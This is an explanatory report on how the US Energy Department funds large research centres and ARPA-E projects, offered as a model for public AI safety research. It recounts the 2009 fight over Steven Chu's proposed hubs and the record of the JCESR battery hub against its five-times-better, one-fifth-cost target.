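# The US Energy Department's Innovation Hubs and Frontier Research Centers as models for public AI safety research

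## What are the hubs, the frontier research centres and ARPA-E?

The United States Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons, cleans up the sites where they were made, and funds research on energy and the physical sciences. Since 2007 it has spent part of its research budget on large centres, each of which brings many institutions together on one mission. There are four types. The Bioenergy Research Centers study how to make fuels and products from plants. The Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRCs) do basic science. The Energy Innovation Hubs each work on one named problem. The Earthshot Research Centers do basic research for the department's cost-reduction goals, the Energy Earthshots. The department also funds high-risk energy technology through the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which spreads its money over many short projects.

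Planners of publicly funded AI safety research, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, look at these cases because they too must choose between a few large centres and many small projects. The department has funded both at once for more than fifteen years, renewing some centres and closing others, so planners can see what followed from each choice.

### Offices and laboratories

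The Office of Science funds basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product. Its 2026 budget is $8.25 billion, according to the Department of Energy's budget request to Congress, *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, and no other federal body spends more on basic research in the physical sciences. Its largest programme, Basic Energy Sciences, covers materials and chemistry and funds both the EFRCs and the hubs for batteries and for fuels from sunlight. Of the programme's $2.53 billion for 2026, the EFRCs get $130 million and the hubs about $47 million, while more than half goes to x-ray sources, neutron sources and similar facilities that outside scientists use.

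The applied energy offices each look after a group of technologies and want results that companies can deploy. They include the Office of Nuclear Energy and the Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation, which took over the department's work on efficiency and renewable energy in a recent reorganisation. Both the applied offices and the Office of Science have run hubs. According to the Department of Energy's page on the hubs, those under the Office of Science carry early-stage research as far as a research prototype, while those under the nuclear and manufacturing offices may continue to the point of commercialization.

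Much of the work happens at the national laboratories. The government owns the sites and, with one exception, hires a contractor to run each of them. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago has led the battery research since the first battery hub and employs some 3,800 people. A company set up by the University of Chicago manages it for the Office of Science, under a new five-year contract that began on 1 October 2026 (University of Chicago, *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*). Other laboratories report to an applied office, such as Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation, which oversees the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (National Laboratory of the Rockies, *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

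National laboratories compete with universities, companies and nonprofit organizations to lead centres, and they also join centres that others lead. Under the current EFRC rules, if a university leads a centre and a national laboratory is its partner, the department deducts the laboratory's share from the university's award and sends it to the laboratory under the laboratory's own contract. The university's director therefore has to coordinate a partner that the university does not pay.

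### How a five-year award depends on one-year money

Congress funds the department through annual appropriations. Fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The President sends a request, the House and the Senate each write a bill, and the two chambers agree on a sum, which can be far from the request. For 2027, the President requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science and the House bill would provide $8.53 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

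A centre's award runs for four or five years, so the department announces most of it before Congress has appropriated the money. For the latest EFRC competition, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $352 Million for Energy Frontier Research Centers* (2026) splits the $352 million into $88 million of 2026 money and $264 million, three quarters of the total, that depends on later appropriations. The department also reserves the right to fund any, all or none of the applications.

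Congress appropriates most of the Office of Science's money "to remain available until expended", so a centre can keep what it has not spent when the fiscal year ends on 30 September and run on it for a while. But next year's instalment still has to come from Congress.

Congress can also single out a type of centre, because the larger ones have their own budget lines. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) lists separate amounts in a 2027 spending bill for the EFRCs, the battery hub and the fuels-from-sunlight hub. A line can also drop to zero. The Department of Energy's *Basic Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows $7 million for the Earthshot centres in 2025 and nothing in 2026, although the department had chosen them only in 2023. A centre with an empty line may still be running on older money or another programme's funds, but it is getting no new money from this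 programme.

### Five ways to fund a research team

**Hubs.** Steven Chu, the physicist who was Energy Secretary from 2009 to 2013, modelled the hubs on the great industrial laboratories, Bell Laboratories above all. The offer that the Department of Energy (2009) made was $22 million in the first year and up to $25 million in each of the next four, or at most $122 million per hub. For that it wanted a single integrated team, "ideally working under one roof", that would carry a problem from basic research through engineering to the point where industry could take over. The Secretary picked the topics. (He asked for eight hubs, and Congress at first paid for three.)

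Hubs have since become smaller and more focused on basic science, at least in the Office of Science. Its funding for making fuels from sunlight, $20.8 million a year, now supports two centres, or about $10 million each if they share it equally. For batteries, Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports $125 million in total for two centres over up to five years, or about $12.5 million a year each if they split it equally over the full five years. The department now describes the work of both pairs as basic science. Hubs are usually described as centres with $20 to $25 million a year, which fits the early hubs but now fits the funding for a whole topic better than that for any one centre. The original scale survives elsewhere in the Office of Science, where the 2027 spending bill has $125 million for five quantum research centres, an average of $25 million each.

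An Energy Frontier Research Center (EFRC) is smaller than a hub and sticks to basic science. The American Institute of Physics's *Uncertain Outlook for DOE's Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009) reproduces a department official's comparison of the two, drawn up when both were new. An EFRC was to deliver knowledge, while a hub was also to deliver materials, components or systems. The department would renew an EFRC for scientific advancement alone, but a hub also had to show an effect on technology. The Secretary chose each hub's topic, while EFRC applicants could choose theirs from a long list of energy-relevant areas.

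The EFRC terms have changed only a little since then. The first 46 centres, announced in 2009, got $2 to $5 million a year for five years. The Department of Energy's *Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRCs)* (2026), the call for the current competition, offers $3 to $4.5 million a year for four years and excludes applied research and technology development. At the expected average of $4 million, the $130 million budget would support about 32 centres at once. Each centre has one director, who must hold a permanent post at the lead institution (tenured, if it is a university). If the director leaves for another employer, the department expects the institution to keep the award and propose a successor. A centre that does not merit long-term support may still get a short, smaller renewal so that its researchers can finish projects and close the centre in an orderly way.

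**Bioenergy Research Centers** are the oldest of the four types and are about the size of the original hubs. The department started three in late 2007 to bring basic and applied researchers together on the obstacles to next-generation biofuels. There have been four since 2017. The Office of Science funds them through its Biological and Environmental Research programme.

The department chose eleven Earthshot Research Centers in 2023, each led by a national laboratory. They are about the size of EFRCs and also do only basic research, but each is tied to a cost target that an applied office is pursuing, such as cheaper clean hydrogen or cheaper long-duration energy storage.

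**ARPA-E.** ARPA-E funds projects rather than building centres. The department launched it in 2009, modelled on the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to support technologies that might transform an industry but are too risky for industry to fund. Its 2026 budget is $350 million, more than the combined funding for the EFRCs and the Office of Science's hubs. Awards are typically a few million dollars over one to three years. Programme directors are technical experts on short appointments at the agency. Each one frames a problem and then oversees a portfolio of separately run projects, some of which are expected to fail. To keep its funding, a project must reach results agreed in advance, called go/no-go milestones. A programme director can therefore end a weak project within months, whereas a centre normally faces its hardest test at the end of its term. The evidence is mixed on whether this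 approach produces better technology.

| | Money per year | Term | Institutions | Who directs the work | Test of success | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Up to $25 million in the 2009 design; roughly $10–13 million per centre now in the Office of Science | 5 years | From 6 to about 18 | One director at the lead institution | Peer review of the science and, in the original design, effect on technology | The funding office, at review or renewal; Congress, by cutting the line |
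| EFRC | $3–4.5 million | 4 years (5 at first) | One lead and several partners | One director with a permanent post at the lead institution | Peer review of scientific advancement | Basic Energy Sciences, at renewal; Congress, by cutting the line |
| Bioenergy Research Center | About $25 million at the start | 5 years | One lead and many partners | One director at the lead institution | Peer review of science that serves plant-based fuels and products | The Office of Science, at review or renewal; Congress |
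| Earthshot Research Center | A few million dollars | 4 years | A national laboratory and its partners | One director at the lead laboratory | Basic science that helps to meet a cost target | The Office of Science; Congress |
| ARPA-E project | Typically $1–3 million | 1 to 3 years | Usually one to a few | The project's own leader, under an ARPA-E programme director | Go/no-go milestones | The programme director, in mid-project; Congress, through the agency's budget |

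The top row gives the range of institutions across the hubs described in the DOE Office of Science's *DOE Energy Innovation Hubs*. The smallest hub consists of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, four other universities and a national laboratory. Argonne led the largest, the first battery hub, which also included four other national laboratories, eleven universities, the Army Research Laboratory and a large company.

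### Every hub so far

The department has created ten hubs on six topics, because it followed its first hub on fuels from sunlight with two new ones and did the same for batteries.

| Topic | Hub | Lead institution | Dates | Paid for by | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor simulation | Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL) | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 2010–2020 | Office of Nuclear Energy | Closed after two terms |
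| Fuels from sunlight | Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis (JCAP) | California Institute of Technology | 2010–2020 | Basic Energy Sciences | Closed; two hubs followed |
| Fuels from sunlight | Liquid Sunlight Alliance (LiSA) | California Institute of Technology | 2020– | Basic Energy Sciences | Running; renewed in 2025 |
| Fuels from sunlight | Center for Hybrid Approaches in Solar Energy to Liquid Fuels (CHASE) | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | 2020– | Basic Energy Sciences | Running; renewed in 2025 |
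| Buildings | Energy Efficient Buildings Hub | Pennsylvania State University | From 2010–11 | Energy efficiency office | Closed; off the department's list by late 2016 |
| Batteries | Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR) | Argonne National Laboratory | 2013–2023 | Basic Energy Sciences | Closed after two terms; two hubs followed |
| Batteries | Energy Storage Research Alliance (ESRA) | Argonne National Laboratory | 2024– | Basic Energy Sciences | Running |
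| Batteries | Aqueous Battery Consortium | Stanford University | 2024– | Basic Energy Sciences | Running |
| Critical materials | Critical Materials Institute, later the Critical Materials Innovation Hub | Ames National Laboratory | 2013– | Manufacturing office | Running in 2024 |
| Desalination | National Alliance for Water Innovation (NAWI) | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 2019– | Manufacturing office | Running in 2024 |

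When JCAP and JCESR ended, the department held open competitions on the same topics, but the reactor and buildings hubs had no successors. The winning battery team, ESRA, had much in common with JCESR. Its members are three national laboratories and twelve universities (Berkeley Lab, 2024). Argonne leads it, with the Berkeley and Pacific Northwest laboratories as co-leaders, and all three had belonged to JCESR. An archived Department of Energy page from late 2016 lists four hubs, without the buildings hub, and desalination later became a fifth topic.

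The department announced the current battery hubs in September 2024, but its budget documents treat 2026 as their fourth year of funding, which would make 2027 the fifth and last year of the term. The two hubs under the manufacturing office depend on the budget for the department's applied programs, so their prospects can't be judged from the Office of Science's funding.

The Regional Clean Hydrogen Hubs are a separate programme from the Energy Innovation Hubs. Congress created them in the 2021 infrastructure law, with $8 billion to help companies and their public partners build hydrogen plants and pipelines and find customers. They are industrial projects spread across whole regions, with no research team under a single director, so their results are not evidence of how well the Energy Innovation Hubs work.

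## Why did Steven Chu ask for eight hubs, and why did Congress fund three?

Chu won his Nobel Prize for physics he did at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, and he wanted the Energy Department to work more like it. "DOE must strive to be the modern version of the old Bell Laboratories," he told a House committee in early 2009 (Vote Smart, *Hearing Of The House Science And Technology Committee*, 2009). The hubs, which he nicknamed "Bell Lab-lets", were his main way of doing this.

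### What Chu wanted to copy

Chu told the committee that in the 1920s and 1930s Bell was mostly trying to make vacuum tubes last longer, but a much smaller programme to build a completely new device based on quantum mechanics produced the transistor. He wanted advances of that size in energy, such as car batteries that had two or three times the energy density and could survive 15 years of deep discharges, solar power five times cheaper than the technology of the time, and design software that could cut a building's energy use by up to 80 percent and recover the cost in under ten years.

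Chu doubted that companies would pay for such work. That August, he told the President's science advisers that when a company plans four or five years of research, stock analysts object and the share price suffers. *Chu Lays Out Ambitious Plan for Energy Research*, in the American Physical Society's newspaper *APS News*, covers the meeting.

Chu attributed much of Bell Labs' success to who made the decisions. He told an audience at MIT that leading researchers at Bell controlled the money, and that after talking to the person with the idea, they could say no within an hour or yes within a week (MIT Technology Review, *DOE Energy Hubs on the Brink*, 2009). Anyone with a question could reach a world expert in a conversation or two. In June he made the same case to the House members who write the department's spending bill, praising Bell's scientists for "very clear, very timely decisions" to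 fund a project or drop it (American Institute of Physics, *Energy Secretary Chu Appears Before House Appropriators*, 2009).

The department described the design on 22 July 2009 in a nine-page paper, which AIP's *Administration Highlights Proposed DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009) reproduces in large part. Besides Bell, the department named the Manhattan Project laboratories as models. Economists and policy specialists could join a hub's scientists and engineers where useful. The hub's leaders would follow the work daily and could quickly move money from a weak line of research to a better one. Each hub would have $25 million a year for five years, plus $10 million at the start for renovation and equipment, so that its leaders could recruit good people without having to seek grants every year. In return, Chu expected technology. "It's not about writing research papers anymore," he told the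 science advisers. "You've got to deliver the goods."

Chu asked for eight hubs because he thought the usual ways of organizing research were failing on eight problems: solar electricity, fuels from sunlight, batteries and energy storage, carbon capture and storage, the electricity grid, energy-efficient buildings, materials for extreme conditions such as those inside advanced reactors, and computer simulation of reactors. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that Chu also wanted to change the culture of the national laboratories, and so spread the hubs across all of the department's research.

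### What Bell had and a hub lacks

The hubs most resemble Bell Labs in their internal management. A hub director who can move money within weeks, and who has chemists and engineers down the corridor, works rather like a Bell manager. But much of what made Bell productive came from outside the laboratory, and the Energy Department could not supply it.

Until its breakup in 1984, AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, which gave it a large and steady income to pay for its Bell Laboratories. A hub director has a five-year award but needs Congress to fund each instalment.

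Bell's parent company was also its customer. According to Inside Climate News' *Chu* (2009), Bell's scientists came up with the transistor while looking for something better than the vacuum tube to amplify speech on the company's phone lines. Eric Isaacs, who spent 15 years at Bell and was running Argonne National Laboratory by 2009, said in an interview for Physics Today's *Congress rejects most of Chu’s energy ‘Bell Lab-lets’* (2009) that Bell "had the full value chain" from basic science to engineering. The Energy Department does not manufacture batteries or solar panels, so a hub has to find a company that will take the risk of using its results. Because Chu had promised technology on the market, this is the most serious weakness in the analogy between Bell and the hubs.

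Bell also employed its own scientists and let some of them study a question for years with no foreseeable product. Most hub researchers keep their posts at a university or national laboratory, and the July plan gave a hub five years, another five if it met "very high standards", and a third term only "in extremely rare instances". Howard Anderson, a venture capitalist who taught at MIT, thought it would be hard to keep good people in any case. He told MIT Technology Review that Bell in its best years had not faced 125 venture-capital firms trying to hire its stars, and that scientists on government salaries would be easy to tempt away.

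Chu's goals for the hubs also conflicted. He wanted their scientists to have the freedom to wander that he admired at Bell, yet each hub had an assigned problem and a duty to deliver. By his own account, the transistor was a side bet, made while most of the effort went into vacuum tubes. A hub director can make side bets too, but only within the assigned topic and with a renewal review coming. Chu favored steady money for the hubs but not for ARPA-E, joking to the House committee that nothing focuses the mind like the termination of funding.

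William Aulet, the director of MIT's entrepreneurship centre, believed that industry had moved on from the Bell Labs model. Companies such as Cisco drew on many outside researchers and spun technology off into other firms, and he expected a more open laboratory like this to do better than one that tried to do everything itself. He liked the ties to industry in the department's later descriptions of the hubs. The hubs that eventually opened were alliances of many institutions, so they look more like Aulet's open laboratory than like Bell Labs.

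### From eight hubs to three

In May 2009, Chu asked Congress for $280 million for fiscal year 2010, or $35 million for each of the eight hubs in its first year. The House Appropriations Committee worked out that eight hubs could cost more than $2 billion over ten years.

Byron Dorgan, the chairman of the Senate subcommittee, spoke well of the hubs when Chu testified that month (AIP, *Energy Secretary Chu Testifies Before Senate Appropriators*, 2009), but both appropriations committees cut the request sharply in July. On 8 July the House committee approved $35 million for a single hub under Basic Energy Sciences and let Chu choose the topic. A day later the Senate committee backed the reactor simulation hub and offered $22 million each for fuels from sunlight and buildings, if the department could change the funding source. It rejected the extreme materials hub because the department was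 ending an upgrade to a Los Alamos facility that the committee thought offered the best existing chance to do that research, AIP reported.

The House passed its bill on 17 July. In the floor debate, Representative Ed Pastor, who was managing the bill, called the hubs "a work in progress", while fellow Democrats Jared Polis and Russ Carnahan pressed him for more of them (AIP, *Excerpts from the House Debate on the FY 2010 DOE Funding Bill*, 2009). The department published its nine-page paper five days after the vote. On 27 July the White House said that it "strongly opposes" the cuts. In August, Chu told the science advisers that he had made a mistake by not appealing to members of Congress in person, and that he hoped the Senate's three hubs would prevail.

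On 30 September, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $66 million for the three hubs that the Senate committee had favoured, at $22 million each. They put two of the hubs under the energy efficiency office and one under the nuclear office. They also ruled out any hub within the Office of Science, where the House had wanted to place its only one. The President signed the bill on 28 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*.

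| Topic Chu proposed | Senate committee, July 2009 | Final bill, fiscal 2010 | First hub opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor simulation | Supported | $22 million | 2010 |
| Fuels from sunlight | $22 million, on a condition | $22 million | 2010 |
| Energy-efficient buildings | $22 million, on a condition | $22 million | 2010–11 |
| Batteries and energy storage | No comment | Nothing | 2013 |
| Solar electricity | Nothing | Nothing | Never |
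| Carbon capture and storage | Money for research, none for a hub | Nothing | Never |
| Electricity grid | Nothing | Nothing | Never |
| Extreme materials | Nothing | Nothing | Never |

A shortage of money does not fully explain why Congress funded only three hubs. The same agreement gave the Office of Science $76.9 million for projects that individual members of Congress had requested, more than the three hubs received combined. The U.S. Congress listed these projects in its report on the final bill, including a climate center in Alaska and a fuel cell laboratory. At the time, The New Republic's *Energy Pork* also contrasted the heavily cut hub request with the millions of dollars for members' pet projects.

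In December 2009 the Department of Energy invited applications for the fuels-from-sunlight hub, with the other two calls to follow early in 2010. It planned to spend up to $366 million on the three hubs, or $122 million each. Chu's original plan had allotted $135 million per hub, and the entire reduction came from the first year's funding. Congress had cut the number of hubs from eight to three, but each could still expect about 90 percent of the money in Chu's plan.

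The department's budget documents and both committees give Chu's request as $280 million, but the journalist Eli Kintisch (2009) reported $480 million in *Congress Dubs Energy Hubs Mostly Duds*. He also reported that each hub would get $35 million to start and $25 million in each of the next four years. At those rates, eight hubs would get $480 million over the first two years and $1.08 billion over all five. Kintisch may therefore have counted two years of funding, but this is only an inference from the arithmetic, and he may instead have gotten one digit wrong.

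### The overlap objection and the reply

The House committee's main objection was that the department was already doing this kind of research. It wrote that the hubs "appear to be redundant with existing Department research topics and initiatives", since the EFRCs, the Bioenergy Research Centers and ARPA-E were all pursuing high-risk research on energy. Its best example was batteries. The department had just announced 46 EFRCs, and more than ten of them planned to work wholly or largely on energy storage. One of those was at Argonne, which also wanted the battery hub. The committee warned that another set of centres risked "adding confusion and redundancy to the existing fleet".

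The committee also found that the offices responsible for the hubs had no consistent approach to choosing sites, hiring staff or measuring progress, and could not agree on whether a hub would have its own building or be a "virtual collection of researchers". The list of topics was also unsettled. The budget included a hub for extreme materials, while the July paper listed one for nuclear fuel management instead. The committee still called the hubs "a promising concept", and wanted to fund one and see how it did before reconsidering the rest. But it asked for a report on that hub's progress by 1 April 2010, which was too early because applications for the first hub closed only three days before.

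Chu replied that the programmes did different jobs. EFRCs would do only basic science, ARPA-E would supply what he called, according to AIP, "short, intense hits of money", and a hub would work on one problem for five or ten years.

In March 2010, after the vote, Pastor was still calling the programmes "redundant" and asking whether a hub could do ARPA-E's research, according to AIP's *House Appropriators Question DOE’s Energy R&D Programs* (2010). He also asked how the EFRCs' work differed from that of the national laboratories, and what the fuels-from-sunlight hub had accomplished, though applications for it would not close for another eleven days. Steven Koonin, the department's under secretary for science, answered that "we can see a need for each one of them". Mike Simpson, a Republican from Idaho, said members were wary of paying for the next big idea because the department had recently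 dropped other large programmes, including a nuclear fuel partnership begun under the previous administration.

Chu's reply is a sound defence of the 2009 design. Ten small teams studying battery chemistry can't replace one team that builds and tests a working battery, and the EFRCs were not meant to build one. But the reply depends on the hubs doing the engineering. The Office of Science's hubs have since also turned to basic science, so the committee's objection is stronger now than when it was written. Neither side had results to cite in 2009, because the EFRCs were only months old and ARPA-E had yet to fund its first round of projects.

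### The hubs that came later

Chu asked again for a battery hub in the next budget, requesting $34 million for it and $107 million for all four hubs. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $22 million for the battery hub, under the Office of Science, and proposed to fund the fuels-from-sunlight hub there too. But the hubs were in the same spending bill as dams and harbours, and the administration had asked for half a billion dollars less for water projects that year. Rodney Frelinghuysen, the subcommittee's senior Republican, complained that this had "put us in a bind". Congress then resorted to stopgap laws that, according to the Congressional Research Service, held spending at 2010 levels except where they named a new figure. Under such laws, a new hub needs a special exception.

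The battery hub opened in 2013 under Basic Energy Sciences, the programme in which Congress had refused to fund any hub in 2009. That same year, the manufacturing office began funding the Critical Materials Institute, which works on materials whose supply is at risk, such as rare earths. This topic was not among Chu's original eight. By June 2015 the House had become more supportive of the hubs. AIP's *House Hearing Finds Support for DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2015) reports that four hub directors testified before a subcommittee whose Republican chairman, Randy Weber, called this kind of research "just common sense", provided that it had proper goals and oversight. The senior Democrat agreed with him.

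## Did the battery hub reach its target of five times the energy at a fifth of the cost?

The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR) never built a battery that met the target. Argonne National Laboratory led the hub from the winter of 2012–13 until June 2023, and the Department of Energy spent $240 million on it. Its researchers produced a large body of battery science and helped start three companies. Ordinary lithium-ion batteries, which the hub had decided not to work on, did come down to the target price.

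### What the target meant in numbers

In a March 2013 fact sheet, JCESR said it wanted, within five years, technologies that would store at least five times as much energy as the batteries of the day at "one-fifth the cost". This target was called five-five-five for short. The department offered up to $120 million over the five years.

*Energy storage emerging* (Trahey, Brushett and colleagues, 2020), a review by the hub's own members, gives the target as a complete battery pack that holds 400 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) and costs $100 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage. Both figures were meant to be fivefold improvements, so the baseline was 80 Wh/kg and $500 per kWh.

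At the baseline, a 100 kWh electric car battery would weigh 1,250 kilograms and cost $50,000. At the target, it would weigh 250 kilograms and cost $10,000. The Nissan Leaf, one of the few electric cars on sale when the hub opened, could go about 70 miles on a charge, and five times the energy would have taken it about 350 miles. That is close to the 400-mile range of a gasoline car, the comparison used in Argonne National Laboratory's *JCESR accomplishments halfway through its five-year charter*.

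Price and lifetime matter for batteries on the electricity grid, but weight hardly does. Trahey and colleagues estimated that electricity from a lithium-ion battery then cost ten times as much as electricity from an efficient gas plant, and three to four times as much as electricity from gas plants that run only at peak demand. The hub wanted storage to be as cheap as gas turbines. According to JCESR slides, a grid battery should also last 20 years and 7,000 charges, or about one charge a day, and return 95 percent of the energy put into it.

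The $500 baseline was lower than the prices buyers were paying. Trahey and colleagues give about $1,100 per kWh for an average pack in 2010. *JCESR Scientific Progress and Technological Impact* (Crabtree, 2022), by the hub's founding director, gives $825 per kWh for a grid battery in 2012. A fifth of $825 is $165, so the $100 target required a larger cut than "one-fifth the cost" suggests.

### Why the hub ruled out lithium-ion

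In a lithium-ion battery, lithium ions with a single positive charge move between two solid electrodes and slot into the crystal structure of each. Crabtree (2014), in *The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research*, argued that these batteries were improving too slowly to reach a factor of five, getting only 8 percent better and 5 percent cheaper each year. At those rates, they would have needed about 21 years to become five times better and about 31 to become five times cheaper.

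He also thought that companies already had good reasons to improve lithium-ion batteries, because even a 5 percent gain pays well in such a large market. Few could take the risk of developing an entirely new battery. It would need a new anode, cathode and electrolyte (the material that carries ions between the two electrodes), each five times better than the lithium-ion version and all chemically compatible.

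For cars, the hub tried replacing lithium with ions that carry two or three charges, such as magnesium. It also tried lithium-sulfur and lithium-oxygen batteries, which store energy by making and breaking chemical bonds. For the grid, it worked on flow batteries, which pump liquids from tanks through a unit where they react. Bigger tanks let a flow battery store more energy without a bigger reaction unit.

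Crabtree admitted that five years was a short time to reach the target. Lithium-ion batteries had taken about twenty years to get from an idea in the early 1970s to a product in the early 1990s. But he wrote that the hub had refused to swap its goal for safer ones that would not transform anything. The hub did limit its promise to two prototypes, one for cars and one for the grid, rather than finished products. The prototypes had to be capable of reaching the factors of five once a manufacturer scaled them up, and the hub would judge this with a cost projection.

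### Using cost models to reject batteries before building them

The researchers started with the target energy and cost, and used a model of a whole battery to calculate the minimum voltage and capacity that its materials would need. Crabtree called these "floors". Other members of the hub then simulated thousands of candidate materials and discarded those that fell below the floors, usually a large fraction of them.

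They saved time by doing the quick calculations first. For the magnesium-type batteries, they calculated each material's voltage, capacity and crystal stability, then ran the slow calculation of how easily ions move through the crystal only for the materials that passed. By 2014 they had narrowed 1,800 pairs of ion and cathode to 30 worth simulating further or testing in the laboratory.

The most useful result concerned lithium-oxygen batteries, which have a very high energy density if one counts only the materials that react. But a car would also need equipment to remove carbon dioxide and moisture from the air, or pumps and tanks for pure oxygen. When modellers included this equipment, the casing and the other inactive parts, the energy density fell by up to a factor of ten, even assuming that chemists had solved all the remaining problems. The hub moved its emphasis from lithium-oxygen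 to lithium-sulfur, so the modelling saved it years of building the wrong battery, though some work on lithium-air cells continued.

The same study showed that a lithium-ion battery with an advanced cathode and a pure lithium metal anode might store more energy per litre than a lithium-oxygen battery. The hub had excluded lithium-ion because the technology was improving too slowly, but its own model now showed that lithium-ion still had plenty of room to improve.

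### What the hub had at the end of its first term

Halfway through its first term, the hub had designed five prototypes. In a 2022 talk, Crabtree counted four laboratory demonstrations for the whole term. Vetrano and Srinivasan's 2023 slides, *DOE's Fundamental Science Underpinning Energy Storage*, list four lines of work for those years: lithium-sulfur, multiply charged ions, flow batteries based on organic molecules, and a sulfur flow battery that takes in oxygen from the air.

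The hub measured improvements in these cells, but they were small and at an early stage. One flow cell with conductive particles floating in its liquid reached five times the capacity of the same cell with a conventional current collector. A flow cell that used a tilting table instead of pumps ran for several tens of cycles. Researchers also built rechargeable cells with magnesium, zinc and calcium, and a lithium-air cell that lasted 700 cycles in untreated air. An organic flow battery reached 3.2 volts in work published in 2019, after the first term ended.

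The 2020 review gives these cells' voltage and number of cycles, but not their price or the energy per kilogram of a complete pack. A cell can last 700 cycles and still be too heavy or expensive for a car, so these results don't show that any of the batteries would have met the target in production.

The wording of the goal also changed. At the halfway point, the hub still promised two prototypes that could reach five times the energy density at one-fifth the cost. JCESR's later summary of the first term described them as prototypes that "significantly reduce cost/kWh and increase energy density", without the factors of five. Crabtree's slides included "5x energy density, 1/5 cost", but a year later Vetrano and Srinivasan's slides gave the 2012 vision as fundamental science for batteries that could meet the targets.

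The hub had published 402 papers and recorded 41 inventions by 2018. Three start-ups came out of its work:

- **Blue Current** is developing solid electrolytes made from polymers. They could replace the flammable liquid in today's batteries.
- **Sepion** makes polymer membranes with pores so fine that they block some molecules by size. In a flow battery, such a membrane keeps the two liquids from mixing, and the hub hoped it would be much cheaper than the usual kind.
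- **Form Energy**, which started in 2017, set out to sell the sulfur battery that takes in air.

Form Energy is the most successful of the three. By April 2022 it had raised $360 million and was planning a 150 megawatt-hour battery in Minnesota that could run at full power for 100 hours, and one up to ten times that size in Georgia. By then, though, it had switched from sulfur to iron. Its batteries were also meant for cloudy or windless periods that last for days, a use the original target left out because it set no minimum discharge time for grid batteries.

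### What happened to lithium-ion prices

While the hub was looking for a replacement for lithium-ion batteries, manufacturers were making them much cheaper. The table combines pack prices from the research firm BloombergNEF's annual survey with other figures that the hub's members used. Its prices for 2023 to 2025 come from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), and those for 2026 come from Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*.

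| Year | Average lithium-ion pack, per kWh | The battery hubs at that time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,100 | Congress has refused to fund a battery hub | Trahey and colleagues |
| 2018 | $181 | JCESR starts its second term | Crabtree |
| 2021 | $137 | Second term | Crabtree |
| 2023 | $139 | JCESR closes | Energy-Storage.news |
| 2024 | $115 | The department announces two new hubs | Energy-Storage.news |
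| 2025 | $108 | Both new hubs running | Energy-Storage.news |
| 2026 | $117 | Both new hubs running | Kothari |

Battery prices rose in 2026 for the second time since the surveys began in 2010. The rise was 5 percent after inflation, according to TGRT Haber's *Batarya fiyatlarında dört yıl sonra bir ilk! Düşüş dönemi sona erdi* (2026), and about 8 percent before adjusting for inflation.

Crabtree's slides show a price of $825 per kWh for a grid battery in 2012 and $181 for lithium-ion in 2018. The two prices may not cover exactly the same product, but together they suggest a fall of about 22 percent a year. Crabtree had used a rate of 5 percent a year to argue against working on lithium-ion. In his slide on the 2018 renewal, he credits lithium-ion with the fivefold cost reduction.

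Lithium-ion batteries have now roughly met the $100 target as well. Packs for electric cars cost less than $100 per kWh in 2024 and 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), but rose to $104 in 2026. Packs for grid storage cost $70 in 2025 and $89 in 2026. These are global averages. The average for all packs in North America was $145 in 2026, still above the hub's target, partly because of tariffs.

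On the grid, batteries now beat gas by at least one measure. Rzeczpospolita's *Przełom cenowy na rynku baterii. Co tanieje, a co drożeje?* (2026) covers another BloombergNEF study, in which a typical four-hour battery project cost $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025 and an efficient gas plant cost $102. Gas plants had become 16 percent more expensive that year, but even at the earlier price of about $88 they would have lost to batteries. (A gas plant can run for days and a four-hour battery can't, so the two are not full substitutes.)

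The energy half of the target looks much further away. In late 2017, near the end of the hub's first term, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electrochemical Energy Storage* (2017) listed a goal of 235 Wh/kg for car battery packs, well below the hub's 400, at the same $100 per kWh. USABC, the American carmakers' battery research consortium, lists a goal of 450 Wh/kg for a single cell. Because a pack weighs more than its cells, a pack of such cells would reach 400 Wh/kg only if the cells made up at least 89 percent of its weight.

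### How the 2018 renewal changed the mission

The department renewed JCESR from July 2018, after what Argonne National Laboratory's *JCESR Concludes Decade-Long Mission, Leaves Lasting Impact on Battery Science* calls an "uncertain period". Crabtree explained the new mission by saying that energy storage had "outgrown" the old one. Electric cars had closed or narrowed the gaps in range and cost, lithium-ion had become cheap, and the need to cut carbon emissions had created demand for storage that lithium-ion was poorly suited to provide.

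Trahey and colleagues give the example of a 600-mile regional flight by electric aircraft, which would need at least 800 Wh/kg, twice the hub's original target. Airlines would care less about the battery's price because most of their costs come from operations. A grid that runs on wind and sun, by contrast, needs very cheap batteries that can discharge for days. No single battery can serve both, so the hub gave up on the idea of one battery for every use.

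In the first term, the researchers had started from the performance of a finished battery and worked down to its materials. In the second, they started from atoms and molecules, aiming for an understanding that would help anyone design a battery for a particular use. They concentrated on organic molecules for flow batteries, materials for ions with more than one charge, and how ions move through liquids and solids. The new mission had no numerical target or date for a prototype.

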